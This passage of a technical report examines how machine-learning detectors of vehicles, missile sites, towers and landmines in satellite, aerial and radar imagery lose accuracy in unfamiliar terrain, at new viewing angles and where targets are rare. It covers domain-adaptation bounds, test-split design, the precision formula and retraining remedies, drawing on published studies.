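The divergence, d, measures how different the two sets of images are for a given family of models, such as all networks with the same design. Any two models in the family disagree on some fraction of the old images and some fraction of the new ones, and d is twice the largest gap between these fractions for any pair. Disagreement matters because two models can give identical answers on every image of sand but different answers on snow, so the labelled images of sand cannot be used to choose between them.

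The last term, λ (lambda), is the lowest total error that any single model in the family can reach, adding its error on the old images to its error on the new ones. If farmers in the new terrain drive the same kind of truck that the army drives in the old terrain, no model that uses images alone can label the truck correctly in both places, so λ is large.

The proof compares the model in use with this best joint model. On new images, the error rate of the model in use is at most the joint model's error rate plus the rate at which the two models disagree. By the definition of d, that disagreement rate is at most ½ d higher than on old images, where it cannot exceed the sum of the two models' error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

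With an old error of 5%, a half-divergence of 30% and a λ of 10%, the bound puts the new error at 45% or less. The actual error could still be 5%.

Even this limit can't be calculated for a real deployment, because calculating λ requires correct labels from the new terrain. Ben-David and colleagues concede that anyone with enough of these labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt an old model. Leaving λ out isn't safe either. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes an example in which the old error and a measure of divergence are both small, but this does not guarantee good performance in the new setting.

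The divergence is easier to estimate because it needs no labels. Researchers train a second model to tell old images from new ones and treat its success as a sign of high divergence. But almost any network can tell desert from snowy forest, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the bound becomes loose when the two sets are easy to tell apart. The divergence also depends on the worst pair of models in the family, regardless of which model is in use. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022) calls this overly conservative, since the term is the same for a carefully trained network as for one with random weights.

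Estimating d from a limited number of images adds a further allowance, which grows with the complexity of the models, measured by their VC dimension (the largest number of images that the family can label in every possible way). If the VC dimension were one million and developers had 100,000 unlabelled images from each terrain, the paper's formula would add about 62 to the limit, far more than the maximum possible error rate of 1.

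The bound is also a poor measure for a search because it covers errors across all squares, and very few squares contain vehicles. In the earlier example of 160,000 squares containing 100 vehicles, the system could miss every vehicle and raise 1,500 false alarms while still meeting a guarantee that at most 1% of squares are wrong.

Ben-David and colleagues tested the formula's logic on Amazon product reviews, with models that judged whether a review was positive or negative. They did not present the formula as a way to predict error rates, and for two of the product types the distance term alone was well above one half, the error rate expected from tossing a coin. But models made more errors when the product type they were trained on was less like the clothing reviews used for testing. The theory is therefore useful for explaining what makes it risky to move a model to new conditions.

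Any remedy that uses only old labels and new images has a limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* includes a proof that if some kinds of image never occur in the training data, two situations can match on everything in those data and still have different correct labels for the missing kinds. For example, white humps in a snowy field could be tanks in one country and haystacks in another, and no algorithm trained only on images of sandy terrain can tell which without outside knowledge.

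### Experiments on viewing angle

SpaceNet MVOI, a satellite dataset from 2019, allows an unusually clean test of how viewing angle affects accuracy. On 22 December 2009, the WorldView-2 satellite photographed the same 665 square kilometres of Atlanta 27 times within five minutes, at angles from 7.8 to 54 degrees away from straight down. Season, weather, buildings and the sun's position were practically identical in all 27 images. Weir and colleagues used nearly 127,000 hand-drawn building outlines to train and test several networks. The table shows F1 scores for the best of them.

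| Angle of the test images | Trained on steep views only (up to 25°) | Trained on all angles | Trained on the same range as the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25° | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 25° to 40° | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 40° and above | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

The score of the network trained on steep views fell from 0.59 to 0.04 on the most slanted images. A network trained on those images scored only 0.27 on them, so more than half of the fall came from the images being harder. The rest, from 0.27 to 0.04, came from the first network not having been trained on such images. Many studies of new terrain cannot separate these two causes because they have no model trained in the new place for comparison.

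Slanted images are also coarser, and the ground width of each pixel grew from 46 centimetres to 1.67 metres over the pass. To check whether this explained the loss, the researchers reduced every image to the coarsest resolution and retrained the network. Its scores hardly changed, at 0.59, 0.41 and 0.22. Lighting did seem to matter, as networks trained on north-facing views did particularly badly on south-facing ones, where buildings showed their shaded sides. The smaller amount of training data may also have contributed.

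The exact losses probably do not apply to vehicles. The outlines marked where each building stands on the ground, but in a slanted image the roof appears to one side of that spot. At 50 degrees, the roof of a 10-metre-tall building shifts by roughly 12 metres, enough for a correct detection of a small house to count as a miss. A truck shifts far less because it is much lower. But vehicles are also much smaller than buildings, so the coarser pixels would probably make them harder to detect.

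### Changing one radar condition at a time

Liu and colleagues ran a similar set of tests on their radar images, changing a different condition in each. The table gives results for one network that classifies vehicles and one detector that also locates them. Polarisation is the orientation of the radar wave, and depression angle is how steeply the radar points down.

| Difference between training and test images | Training images | Vehicles named correctly (ConvNeXt) | AP50 (Faster R-CNN) |
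|---|---|---|---|
| None: random split | 68,091 | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| Radar wavelength | 27,711 | 88.4% | 72.9% |
| Polarisation | 24,361 | 83.1% | 58.3% |
| Depression angle: 15°, then 30° to 60° | 24,361 | 43.1% | 29.0% |
| Direction from which the radar views the vehicle | 18,636 | 21.1% | 26.9% |
| Scene: sandstone and soil, then city, factory and woodland | 19,584 | 16.5% | 35.5% |

Smaller training sets explain only a little of the drop in accuracy. In a separate random split with 18,071 training images and 50 vehicle types, the naming network still scored 81.6%.

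The naming network lost the most accuracy in new scenes, but the detector lost more from a change of angle than from a change of scene. A drop in radar detections over new terrain could therefore be due to the angle rather than the landscape, if the satellite also passed on a different side or at a different height above the horizon. These results come from a drone that flew at 400 metres or lower and produced images with a resolution of 12 to 15 centimetres, so the percentages would be different for satellite radar.

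Shaya looked at depression angle more closely, keeping the amount of training data fixed. Networks named 57% of vehicles correctly when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help.

In another test, 30 types of vehicle had training images at the test angle and 10 did not. When there was a 45-degree gap between the test angle and the training images of those 10 types, the network correctly named only 9% of the test images of them, compared with 22% when no type had training images at the test angle. It mislabeled about nine in ten as one of the other 30 types. Military image libraries probably have similar gaps for an adversary's newest vehicles, so a network would likely mistake them for types it has more images of.

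### Testing with generated images

Real datasets rarely contain every mix of scene, season and weather, so researchers have begun to generate the missing images. For *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, a study funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) used Google's Imagen 3 to generate 5,453 overhead images covering nine types of scene. They tested nine detectors on these images, made by training each of three designs separately on three sets of real photographs. They counted a scene type as weak if a detector's AP50 there was more than one percentage point below its overall score.

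All nine detectors were weak on urban scenes, seven on industrial scenes and two on desert scenes. The team then added 2,000 to 2,300 real photographs for each weak scene type, taken over Miami, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and retrained the detectors. AP50 rose noticeably in eight of the nine cases, with the largest gain from 81.6% to 95.0%. For two of the three designs, adding the same number of photographs from unrelated sources worsened results in most scene types.

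This is good evidence that well-chosen images help more than the same number of arbitrary ones, but weaker evidence about new terrain. The gains were measured on the generated images, so they may not fully carry over to real ones. Detectors performed poorly on urban scenes even when trained on DOTAv2, where urban and residential areas are the most common scenes. Crowded vehicles and tall buildings may make cities hard for detectors even when the terrain is familiar.

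It is also harder to isolate the causes of lower accuracy with the generated pictures than with the Atlanta images. In one failed edit, a request to change the weather from cloudy to sunny also changed the cars. Two AI models proposed boxes around the vehicles, and a person then accepted or rejected each box. Vehicles that both models missed therefore stayed unlabelled, and these may well have been the hardest to detect.

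### Random and regional test splits

Developers measure accuracy on images they kept out of training, and the result depends heavily on how they choose those images. They commonly cut large satellite images into tiles, shuffle the tiles, and set aside a fifth for testing.

Most test tiles then have neighbours in the training set that show the same fields on the same day, in the same sunlight and haze. If tiles overlap, as they do in Van Etten's software, the same truck can appear in both sets. A network that has learned the colour of the local soil or the look of one convoy will score well, and the score will not show that this knowledge is useless elsewhere.

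A random split of the sandstone radar images puts near-copies of almost every test image into the training set. The drone recorded each vehicle from each position in two wavelengths and four polarisations, which gives eight nearly matching images. If 70% of all images are randomly chosen for training, the chance that a test image has at least one of its seven partners there is over 99.9%. The 96.0% in the table above comes from a random split with this flaw. Shaya warns against new random splits for a related reason, because images of a vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates.

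A stricter method is to test on whole regions left out of training. Weir and colleagues kept all 27 views of each Atlanta tile together in either the training set or the test set, which prevents the most obvious duplication, but the test tiles still came from the same city on the same day as the training tiles. Their network scored 0.68 on the steepest of those test images and 0.01 on images of Las Vegas.

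Accuracy does not always fall so sharply. Van Etten took all test images from different regions than the training images, to "penalize overtraining on background features", and reserved all of Utah for testing cars. The average F1 of 0.90 for Utah cars, quoted at the start, was therefore measured in a region not used for training. The training cars came from several places, and a car on an American street probably looks much the same in Utah as elsewhere.

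The 19,807 test cars in Utah are enough to measure accuracy precisely there, but Utah is only one region. Military users need to know how much accuracy varies between regions, and estimating that requires testing on several held-out regions. With ten labelled regions, developers can train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on all ten. The lowest of the ten scores may be more useful than the average.

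Developers also have to keep the held-out region out of every other decision about the model. If they use it to set the confidence threshold or choose between versions, the score will again be too high. Seasons have to be held out too, because summer images of a new region don't show how well a model works in winter. And the regions have to differ from one another about as much as the place of deployment differs from all of them. For example, a test using ten towns in the American Southwest would give a poor estimate of errors in a snow-covered birch forest, even if the training and test towns were carefully separated.

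## False alarms where targets are rare

Even a carefully held-out test region can give a misleading precision if it contains many more vehicles than the land a military later searches. Developers tend to test on images with many objects because they need those objects to measure recall.

### The precision formula

Let d be the target density, the number of real objects of interest per square kilometre. An area of A square kilometres then contains d × A objects. A detector with recall R finds d × R × A of them. If it makes F false alarms per square kilometre, it also raises F × A wrong alarms. Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms gives the precision, and the area cancels out:

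precision = dRA / (dRA + FA) = dR / (dR + F)

Half of the alarms are wrong when F equals dR. If a detector has a precision of 99% and the objects become a hundred times rarer while R and F stay the same, precision falls to about 50%. If they become a hundred times rarer again, it falls to about 1%. This is pure label shift, because only the number of objects has changed.

### Vehicles in the desert

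*Ensemble Learning techniques for object detection in high-resolution satellite images* (Vilhelm, Limbert and colleagues, 2022) shows how large this effect can be. It reports tests of a vehicle detector from Earthcube, a French company that built image-analysis software for defence and security users. The tests used two sets of WorldView-3 satellite images with 30-centimetre pixels. On the first set, which mixed towns, vegetation, coast and desert, the detector had an F1 score of 92%. On the second, which showed 36 desert sites, it found 91.85% of the vehicles and made 15.04 false alarms per square kilometre at the lower of two confidence thresholds.

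The desert had 4.0 vehicles per square kilometre, so the detector made about 3.7 correct detections per square kilometre. It also raised 15.04 false alarms over the same area, so its precision was 3.7 ÷ (3.7 + 15.04), or about 20%.

| | Mixed terrain | Desert |
|---|---|---|
| Area tested | 31.2 km² | 608.3 km² |
| Vehicles per km² | 583.6 | 4.0 |
| Recall | 92% (assumed) | 91.85% |
| False alarms per km² | About 47 (calculated) | 15.04 |
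| Precision | 92% (assumed) | About 20% (calculated) |

The paper gives only the F1 score for mixed terrain, so the table uses an assumed 92% for both precision and recall. If those figures are right, the detector made about three times as many false alarms per square kilometre in mixed terrain as in the desert. It would have made fewer per square kilometre in mixed terrain only if recall was below about 87% and precision above 97%.

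The collapse in precision was therefore due mainly to the desert's low density of vehicles. With 583.6 vehicles per square kilometre, the desert's false-alarm rate would have given a precision of 97%. The look-alikes that Vilhelm and colleagues point to, such as small trees, rocks and very small buildings, did cause false alarms, but they had a smaller effect on precision.

Precision can collapse even in familiar terrain. Earthcube had trained the detector on 330,000 labelled vehicles from sites around the world, including deserts. In terrain missing from the training images, F might rise and d might fall, which would lower precision further.

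The labelled vehicles were civilian, and the test counted any vehicle as a correct detection. An analyst looking for military vehicles would have to dismiss the correctly detected civilian cars and trucks as well as the false alarms. If one desert vehicle in a hundred were military, only about one alarm in 500 would mark a military vehicle.

An F1 score does not show most of this. In the desert, F1 is about 0.32, although recall was almost the same as the 92% assumed for mixed terrain. Vilhelm and colleagues left F1 out of their desert results because it is very unstable when vehicles are so scarce. They instead reported recall and false alarms per square kilometre, which a user can put into the formula with an estimate of vehicle density.

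Testers can measure F on scenes known to be empty, where every alarm is false. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) reports that one detector searching for people made about 21 false detections per image in forest scenes with nobody in them. According to the study, detectors with similar overall accuracy can produce very different numbers of false alarms.

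### Removing false alarms from the same images

Earthcube tried to raise precision in the desert in two ways, by setting a stricter confidence threshold and by combining several predictions for each image. In one version of the second method, the software ran the network seven times, transforming the image and randomly switching off different parts of the network each time, and then merged the results. In another, it combined the predictions of five copies of the network saved during extra training. Combining predictions can reduce false alarms because a real truck will probably score well in most of them, while a rock may resemble a truck in only some.

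| Threshold | Predictions combined | Recall | False alarms per km² | Precision (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1 | 91.9% | 15.04 | 20% |
| Lower | 5 | 91.9% | 10.32 | 26% |
| Lower | 7 | 92.7% | 11.16 | 25% |
| Stricter | 1 | 86.2% | 6.43 | 35% |
| Stricter | 5 | 85.9% | 4.77 | 42% |
| Stricter | 7 | 85.5% | 3.40 | 50% |

Over the whole desert test area, the stricter threshold cut false alarms from about 9,100 to 3,900 but raised missed vehicles from about 200 to 340. Combining seven predictions then cut false alarms to about 2,100 and added fewer than 20 misses, but required seven times the computing. The gains may be slightly overstated because the company had already tuned the number and type of predictions, and the paper does not report whether the company used the same desert images to do so.

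Half of the alarms were wrong even in the most precise version of the software, and no human expert took the test. The paper still concludes that combining predictions brings vehicle detection to the level of a human expert, and that the software could run "without any human looking at the images".

### Searching thousands of square kilometres

A precision of 50% would be remarkable in a search for missile launchers, which are far rarer than cars in a desert. Suppose ten launchers are hidden in 10,000 square kilometres, an area slightly smaller than Lebanon. A detector with 90% recall finds nine of them. At ten false alarms per square kilometre, the rate reported for Maven in Ukraine, it also raises 100,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 11,000 is correct. To reach a precision of 50%, the detector could raise only nine false alarms in the whole area.

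A detector that scores high accuracy on test images can still produce many false alarms where targets are rare. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* that a detector with 99% accuracy would make 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres, because it has to classify millions of small, overlapping squares.

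The same University of Missouri group had already done a search on this scale in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017). It covered 88,643 square kilometres of south-eastern China, near Taiwan, in images with 1-metre pixels. The area held 16 known missile sites, or one for every 5,500 square kilometres. A typical site is a ring of four to six launch pads around a command post, and the study included only sites less than about 250 metres across.

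The team trained a network on 94 sites elsewhere in China and, for each site, four images of land 5 kilometres away. The team measured accuracy by cross-validation, testing the network on each fifth of the images in turn after training it on the rest. The network recognised 96.7% of the sites and correctly rejected 99.7% of the other images, an average of 98.2%. One test image in five contained a site, so these rates imply a precision of nearly 99%.

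In the real search, the network examined 19.7 million overlapping squares and marked 9,278 of them at a confidence of 99% or more. Software merged neighbouring marks and discarded isolated ones, leaving 2,079 candidates. Fifteen of these were real sites, a precision of 0.7%. The network had detected the missing site with 99.999% confidence, but only in a single square, so the software discarded it.

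The detector left one false candidate for every 43 square kilometres, about 1/650 of the rate of Earthcube's detector at its lower threshold. The large size and regular layout of the sites probably helped, and a detector of single trucks would be very unlikely to do as well. But there was only one real site in 5,500 square kilometres, so false candidates still far outnumbered real sites.

The number of false candidates also varied by location. The team divided the area into ten blocks. One coastal block had 62 false candidates per 1,000 square kilometres of land, while an inland block had 9. An analyst using the same network on the same kind of imagery could therefore have nearly seven times as many false candidates to dismiss per square kilometre in one part of south-eastern China as in another.

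The search was still useful, because people could check the candidates quickly. Four people with no experience of image analysis took an average of 42 minutes to go through the list, or 1.2 seconds per candidate. Their average precision was 95% and their average recall was 86%, although one of them rejected four real sites. Three students with more experience, who searched the images without the software, did about as well but took an average of 60 hours. The 42 minutes do not include the roughly 13 hours that computers took to process the images.

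Reviewing the 100,000 false alarms in the launcher example would take 34 hours at 1.2 seconds each. That estimate is probably far too low, since a possible truck a few pixels wide is harder to judge than a ring of launch pads. At ten seconds each, the review would take 278 hours, and the launchers might move long before it ended.

### A second look at each candidate

In 2020 Cannaday and colleagues searched the same part of China again with a better network, which scored 99.4% in cross-validation. It found all 16 sites but also returned 338 false candidates, for a precision of 4.5%. The team then trained separate detectors for launch pads, missiles, launch vehicles and groups of launch vehicles, and ran them on sharper images of the area around each candidate, with 50-centimetre pixels. A small network used the results to decide which candidates to keep.

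The best version that kept all 16 sites had 39 false candidates, a precision of 29%. Another kept 15 sites and had 11 false candidates, a precision of 58%. These precision figures are probably somewhat too high, because the team tried more than 200 combinations of parts and methods and chose the best by their scores on the same 16 sites. Some of the improvement may therefore be luck. A new search in another region would be a fairer test.

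The second stage worked because it checked only the places the first had flagged. Real sites made up one in 22 of those places, compared with fewer than one in a million of the squares in the original search.

A single search for rare objects can still have high precision if almost nothing else looks like them. In *Measuring economic activity from space*, Pamplona Segundo, Pinto and colleagues (2021) counted aircraft in flight around 30 European airports in images from the Sentinel-2 satellites. These satellites record red, green and blue light about half a second apart, so a moving aircraft appears as separate coloured spots, a distinctive pattern that a parked truck lacks. The images contained about three detected aircraft each, in a usable area averaging about 1,800 square kilometres. Only 1.6% of detections were false at the 15 airports used for training, and 2.0% at the other 15.

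### Searching only likely places

Military researchers have long known that a detector cannot simply search everywhere. *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* (Vick, Moore and colleagues, 2002) recommended studying the enemy and the land before searching for hidden ground forces, so that surveillance could focus on the most promising areas and times. Software would then filter out most false targets, and a sharper sensor would photograph the remaining detections. Choosing likely places raises d, and the second sensor lowers F.

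The launcher example illustrates what these steps can achieve. Suppose analysts can identify 200 square kilometres that contain eight of the ten launchers, and a second sensor then confirms 90% of the real launchers but only 5% of the false alarms.

| Search | Launchers found, on average | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 km² | 9 | 100,000 | 0.009% |
| Likeliest 200 km² | 7.2 | 2,000 | 0.4% |
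| Likeliest 200 km², then second sensor | 6.5 | 100 | 6% |

The number of alarms falls from about 100,000 to just over 100, which one person could check in about an hour. But the share of launchers found falls from 90% to 65%, and the two launchers outside the chosen area cannot be found. Users could recover some of the lost detections inside the area by lowering the first detector's threshold. Dougherty (2005) makes a similar point in *Automatic Target Recognition*, a study for the US Air Force, about weapons closing in on a chosen target, when the search area is so small that false alarms are unlikely and users can set the software to detect as much as possible.

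An American radar system of the 1990s combined several of these methods, using limits on terrain, comparison with earlier images and the grouping of vehicles to reduce false alarms. Analysts could also order a sharper image of anything suspicious. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) measured how much sharper images helped the system's recognition software, using 499 radar images of two vehicle types that it was supposed to reject. At a resolution of 1 metre, the software wrongly accepted 302 of them as one of its ten target types, compared with 61 at 30 centimetres. All the vehicles stood at one site in Alabama, so the test provides little evidence about other terrain.

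A second look removes fewer false alarms if it repeats the first look's mistakes. The 5% in the example would be too low if a metal shed looked like a launcher to both sensors, or if an enemy had built decoys to deceive both. Repeated images from one sensor have the same weakness. In *Automating the Wildfire Detection and Scheduling Pipeline with Maneuverable Earth Observation Satellites* (2026), a simulated satellite system mistook bright, dry ground at night for fires. In the published example, checks on later passes removed all of these false alarms except the brightest.

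Searching only likely places also depends on the enemy using them. Vick and colleagues describe how Serbian forces in Kosovo hid in woods and among civilians to avoid detection from the air. An enemy that learns where the search is concentrated can move its launchers elsewhere, and analysts cannot tell from the alarms they review that they have missed those launchers.

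## Measured losses and what retraining recovers

The fairest way to measure how much worse a detector does in a new region is to compare it with a detector trained there, testing both on the same images from that region. The Atlanta tests used this kind of comparison for viewing angle. Comparing one detector's scores in its training region and the new region is easier, but the new region's images may be harder for every detector.

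### Cars in New Zealand and Utah

Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) ran the fairer test on cars in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*. The team came mainly from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, and the laboratory paid for the work. They used aerial photographs of Utah and of Selwyn, a district of New Zealand. Each pixel covers 12.5 centimetres of ground, so a 4.5-metre car is about 36 pixels long, compared with 15 in the sharpest commercial satellite images. This makes the task easier than finding cars in satellite images.

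The researchers cut the photographs into windows 14 metres wide. The New Zealand training set had 29,495 marked vehicles and the Utah set had 26,001, counting some vehicles more than once because they appeared in several windows. The test images came from a part of Utah that neither training set covered. Only 1,510 of the 270,557 test windows contained a vehicle, so false alarms on empty ground affect the scores.

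Annotators marked only the centre of each vehicle. The team drew a fixed-size square around each centre to calculate AP50. A detection counts as correct if it lies within about 1.5 metres of the true centre.

Four detector designs trained in New Zealand had AP50 scores between 53.1 and 63.2 in Utah. The study reports that the same designs scored "at least 25.7% higher" when trained in Utah. This almost certainly means percentage points rather than a relative increase, because the study also describes a rise from 49.2 to 69.3 as 20.1%. If so, every design scored at least 78 when trained in Utah, and the best scored at least 88.

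The two training sets were similar in size, so a lack of examples does not explain the gap. Terrain explains only part of it, because the vehicles were different too. Many vehicles in the Utah images were off-road, on sand and rock, while those in New Zealand were mostly in towns with well-defined roads.

### Generated images of the new region

The team then tried to recover the loss without marking individual vehicles in the Utah images. Its method uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text descriptions, and needs only a yes-or-no label for whether each Utah training image contains a vehicle.

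1. The researchers fine-tune the generator on real images from both places. The descriptions name the place and mention cars if there are any, so the generator learns to produce scenes that look like New Zealand or Utah on request.
2. They generate 10,000 images with cars for each place and another 10,000 of Utah without cars.
3. For each generated image, they save the generator's cross-attention maps. These are grey heat maps of how strongly each part of the picture corresponds to a word in the description, so the map for "car" is usually brightest where there is a car. The team adds two more maps, one for a learned code that represents cars and one for a learned code that represents the background.
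4. A detector trained on real New Zealand images marks the cars in the generated New Zealand images.
5. Another detector learns to find those cars from the heat maps alone. Heat maps contain little local colour or texture, so this detector can also mark cars on the maps for Utah. A small classifier then decides which of the doubtful boxes to keep.
6. The final detector trains on the generated Utah images with these automatic labels, and the team tests it on real photographs of Utah.

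The team also tried using a tool called GLIGEN to generate images with cars in specified positions. This would have been simpler, because the labels would have existed before the pictures. But GLIGEN often left out requested cars or added others elsewhere, which would have made the labels wrong.

The table shows AP50 in Utah for each design. DOTA is a public collection of overhead images, and the team took only the sharpest ones.

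| Detector | Trained in New Zealand | After the remedy | Trained on DOTA | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 53.1 | 69.3 | 52.5 | 75.5 |
| YOLOv5 | 63.2 | 68.8 | 57.6 | 68.5 |
| YOLOv8 | 62.9 | 75.4 | 71.4 | 75.7 |
| ViTDet | 55.7 | 72.0 | 50.4 | 67.1 |

The remedy improved all eight results by 4.3 to 23.0 points. If the gap between New Zealand and Utah training was at least 25.7 points, the remedy recovered at most 63% of it for Faster R-CNN and ViTDet, 49% for YOLOv8 and 22% for YOLOv5. Training on Utah images with every vehicle marked by hand would still have been much better.

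The quality of the automatic labels matters a lot. When the team used only the heat map for the word "car", YOLOv5 scored 62.1, slightly worse than the 63.2 it reached with no remedy.

The team also compared the remedy with published methods. The next table shows Faster R-CNN results wherever possible, to reduce the effect of differences in detector design.

| Method | Needed from Utah | From New Zealand | From DOTA |
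|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 53.1 | 52.5 |
| Best detector prompted with text (OWLv2, a different design) | Nothing | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| Best of three methods using unlabelled images | Images | 49.2 | 42.4 |
| Best of two earlier methods using yes-or-no labels | Images and yes-or-no labels | 63.1 | 68.3 |
| Generated images | Images and yes-or-no labels | 69.3 | 75.5 |

Earlier methods that used the same yes-or-no labels had gained 10.0 points over the New Zealand detector and 15.8 over the DOTA detector. Generated images added only another 6 or 7 points, so the labels probably account for more of the improvement than the generator does.

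Those labels may take a lot of work to produce, because fewer than one in 130 windows in the Utah training set contained a vehicle. To label a window "yes", a person has to find the vehicle, and marking its position then takes only a little longer. Fang and colleagues hope that image-captioning models can eventually supply the labels. In their test, one such model, BLIP-2, was right for only 7% of the Utah images whose captions mentioned a car.

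The method would also be harder to use with satellite images. Stable Diffusion's coarsest heat map is 8 by 8 cells, so the team used small windows to make a car cover more than one cell. In a satellite image at 30 centimetres per pixel, a window with the same number of pixels would show a car about one cell long and less than half a cell wide.

### Power-grid towers

The largest loss comes from a study of electricity towers. Huang, Yang and colleagues (*GridTracer*, 2021) labelled 264 square kilometres of images of Arizona, Kansas and New Zealand, at the 30-centimetre resolution of the sharpest satellites. They trained the same detector in three ways and tested it in each region. They scored it by average precision, counting a detection as correct if it was within 3 metres of the tower's true position.

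| Training images | Arizona | Kansas | New Zealand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three regions | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Test region only | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Other two regions only | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Images from elsewhere could not replace local ones. Arizona had 595 labelled towers, while Kansas and New Zealand together had 2,811. The detector trained on Kansas and New Zealand had far more examples, but it scored 0.06 in Arizona, compared with 0.68 for the one trained on Arizona images. Adding images from elsewhere to local ones did help, raising the average score from 0.57 to 0.61.

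Towers may be an extreme case. Most are poles 5 to 15 metres tall, and from above they have few features apart from their shadows, which vary with the time of day and the ground they fall on. People scored an average of 0.86 on a fifth of the test images. Huang and colleagues suggest that people also use their knowledge of how power lines run from tower to tower. A truck has a more distinctive shape than a pole, so a truck detector would probably lose less.

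### Trucks in Brazil

In *Truck Traffic Monitoring with Satellite Images*, Kaack, Chen and Morgan (2019) trained a detector on satellite images with 31-centimetre pixels, using 2,050 trucks, mainly along a motorway in New York State. The detector worked well in California, although the landscape is very different. It missed a large share of the trucks on a stretch of highway in Brazil that looked much like New York.

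The researchers blame the trucks rather than the land. Brazilian trucks have a more box-shaped cab, and the training images contained no such vehicles.

Fine-tuning on 2,027 Brazilian trucks from only three satellite images improved the counts somewhat, but the evidence is weak because the test had only 95 trucks in three images of one road. The fine-tuned detector also used a lower confidence threshold, 0.02 instead of 0.155, so it discarded fewer boxes. That change alone might account for some of the extra trucks.

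### Landmines in Italy and the United States

The most recent of these experiments is the only one with military objects, although its images come from drones and ground robots rather than satellites. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 versions of nine detector families on images of replica landmines in Italy, then tested them on other Italian images and on images from the United States. The table shows five of the 35 versions, with AP50 on a scale from 0 to 1.

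| Detector | AP50, Italy | AP50, US | Recall, Italy | Recall, US | Precision, Italy | Precision, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-S | 0.908 | 0.470 | 85% | 40% | 92% | 46% |
| RF-DETR-L | 0.880 | 0.799 | 81% | 68% | 93% | 88% |
| Faster R-CNN, larger version | 0.865 | 0.746 | 79% | 58% | 90% | 86% |
| RT-DETR, larger version | 0.788 | 0.187 | 70% | 18% | 93% | 54% |
| D-FINE, largest version | 0.779 | 0.449 | 76% | 36% | 91% | 98% |

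All 35 detectors lost accuracy outside Italy, but by very different amounts. RF-DETR-L lost 9% of its Italian score, and the larger RT-DETR lost 76%. YOLOv12-S scored highest in Italy but lost about half of that score abroad. Another detector scored highest abroad, so a buyer who chose by Italian scores would have missed it.

D-FINE's failure would be especially dangerous in use. Its precision rose from 91% to 98% in the United States, while its recall fell by more than half. Someone checking the alarms would find almost all of them correct and might conclude that the detector had improved, even though it was missing nearly two-thirds of the mines.

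The camera angle, the distance and the appearance of the replicas also changed between the two countries, so these losses are not due to terrain alone. Some of the drop may have come from harder scenes, because the test images were different.

Labeling errors can also look like a loss of accuracy. In the original version of this dataset, the American labels had the names of the two mine types swapped. Five YOLOv8 detectors trained on the original labels averaged 69% in Italy and 10% in the United States. Correcting the names raised the American average to 35% with no change to the detectors, so the swap accounted for about 25 points of the apparent loss.

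### Land use across five continents

One satellite test has been in use since 2021, so it gives some idea of progress. It is a version of Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a set of satellite images of buildings and land, and is part of WILDS, a collection of tests for distribution shift. According to *OT on the Map* (2026), it contains 523,846 images taken between 2002 and 2018. A model has to sort them into 62 types of building and land use. Researchers report the model's accuracy over all test images and in the region where it is least accurate. The regions are roughly continents.

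In *Proposal2Adapter*, Kamakshidasan, Tang and Tasdizen (2026) collected published results and added their own. The table includes CLIP, a network pretrained on pictures and captions from the web.

| Method | Year | Network | All test images | Worst region | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARM | 2021 | Small image network | 45.7% | 27.2% | 18.5 |
| MABN | 2024 | Small image network | 53.2% | 36.6% | 16.6 |
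| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2026 | CLIP, smaller version | 57.3% | 39.4% | 17.8 |
| L2C | 2025 | CLIP, larger version | 61.4% | 46.7% | 14.7 |
| Proposal2Adapter, better version | 2026 | CLIP, smaller version | 59.0% | 46.5% | 12.5 |
| DA-MergeLoRA | 2026 | CLIP, smaller version | 57.6% | 52.3% | 5.3 |

Accuracy in the worst region has nearly doubled since the ARM result. The gap between the two scores is almost as wide for ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP as it was for ARM, so pretraining alone seems to have raised both by about the same amount. DA-MergeLoRA narrowed the gap much further. It trains a small add-on to the network for each group of training images, then uses a few unlabelled images from a new group to decide how to combine the add-ons.

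These results are weaker evidence about new terrain than they seem. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) explains that the training groups are years, and that regions are used only for scoring. Kamakshidasan and colleagues divided the training images more finely, into 55 groups, which matches five regions in each of 11 years. Every continent is therefore in the training data, and the test images are new mainly because they come from later years. FMoW measures how unevenly a model performs across the world, but not how it performs on a region missing from training. Its task is also to classify images of known places, and a model that does this well may still be poor at finding objects such as trucks.

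### Large pretrained models

A foundation model is a large network that developers pretrain on a huge dataset, usually without hand-made labels, and then adapt to many tasks. Geospatial foundation models learn from satellite images and other data about the Earth's surface. If their pretraining data covers the whole planet, no terrain should be entirely new to them.

Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, argues in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that the technology is ready, although US military and intelligence organisations still rely heavily on people searching images by hand. Pierson writes that advances in foundation models have already reduced the need for large, specially labelled datasets and allow systems to "generalize across sensors, environments, and mission contexts with fewer manual annotations". Pierson may know of classified results, but the sources given for this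 claim are an essay by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the Pentagon's AI strategy, neither of which tests detectors in new terrain.

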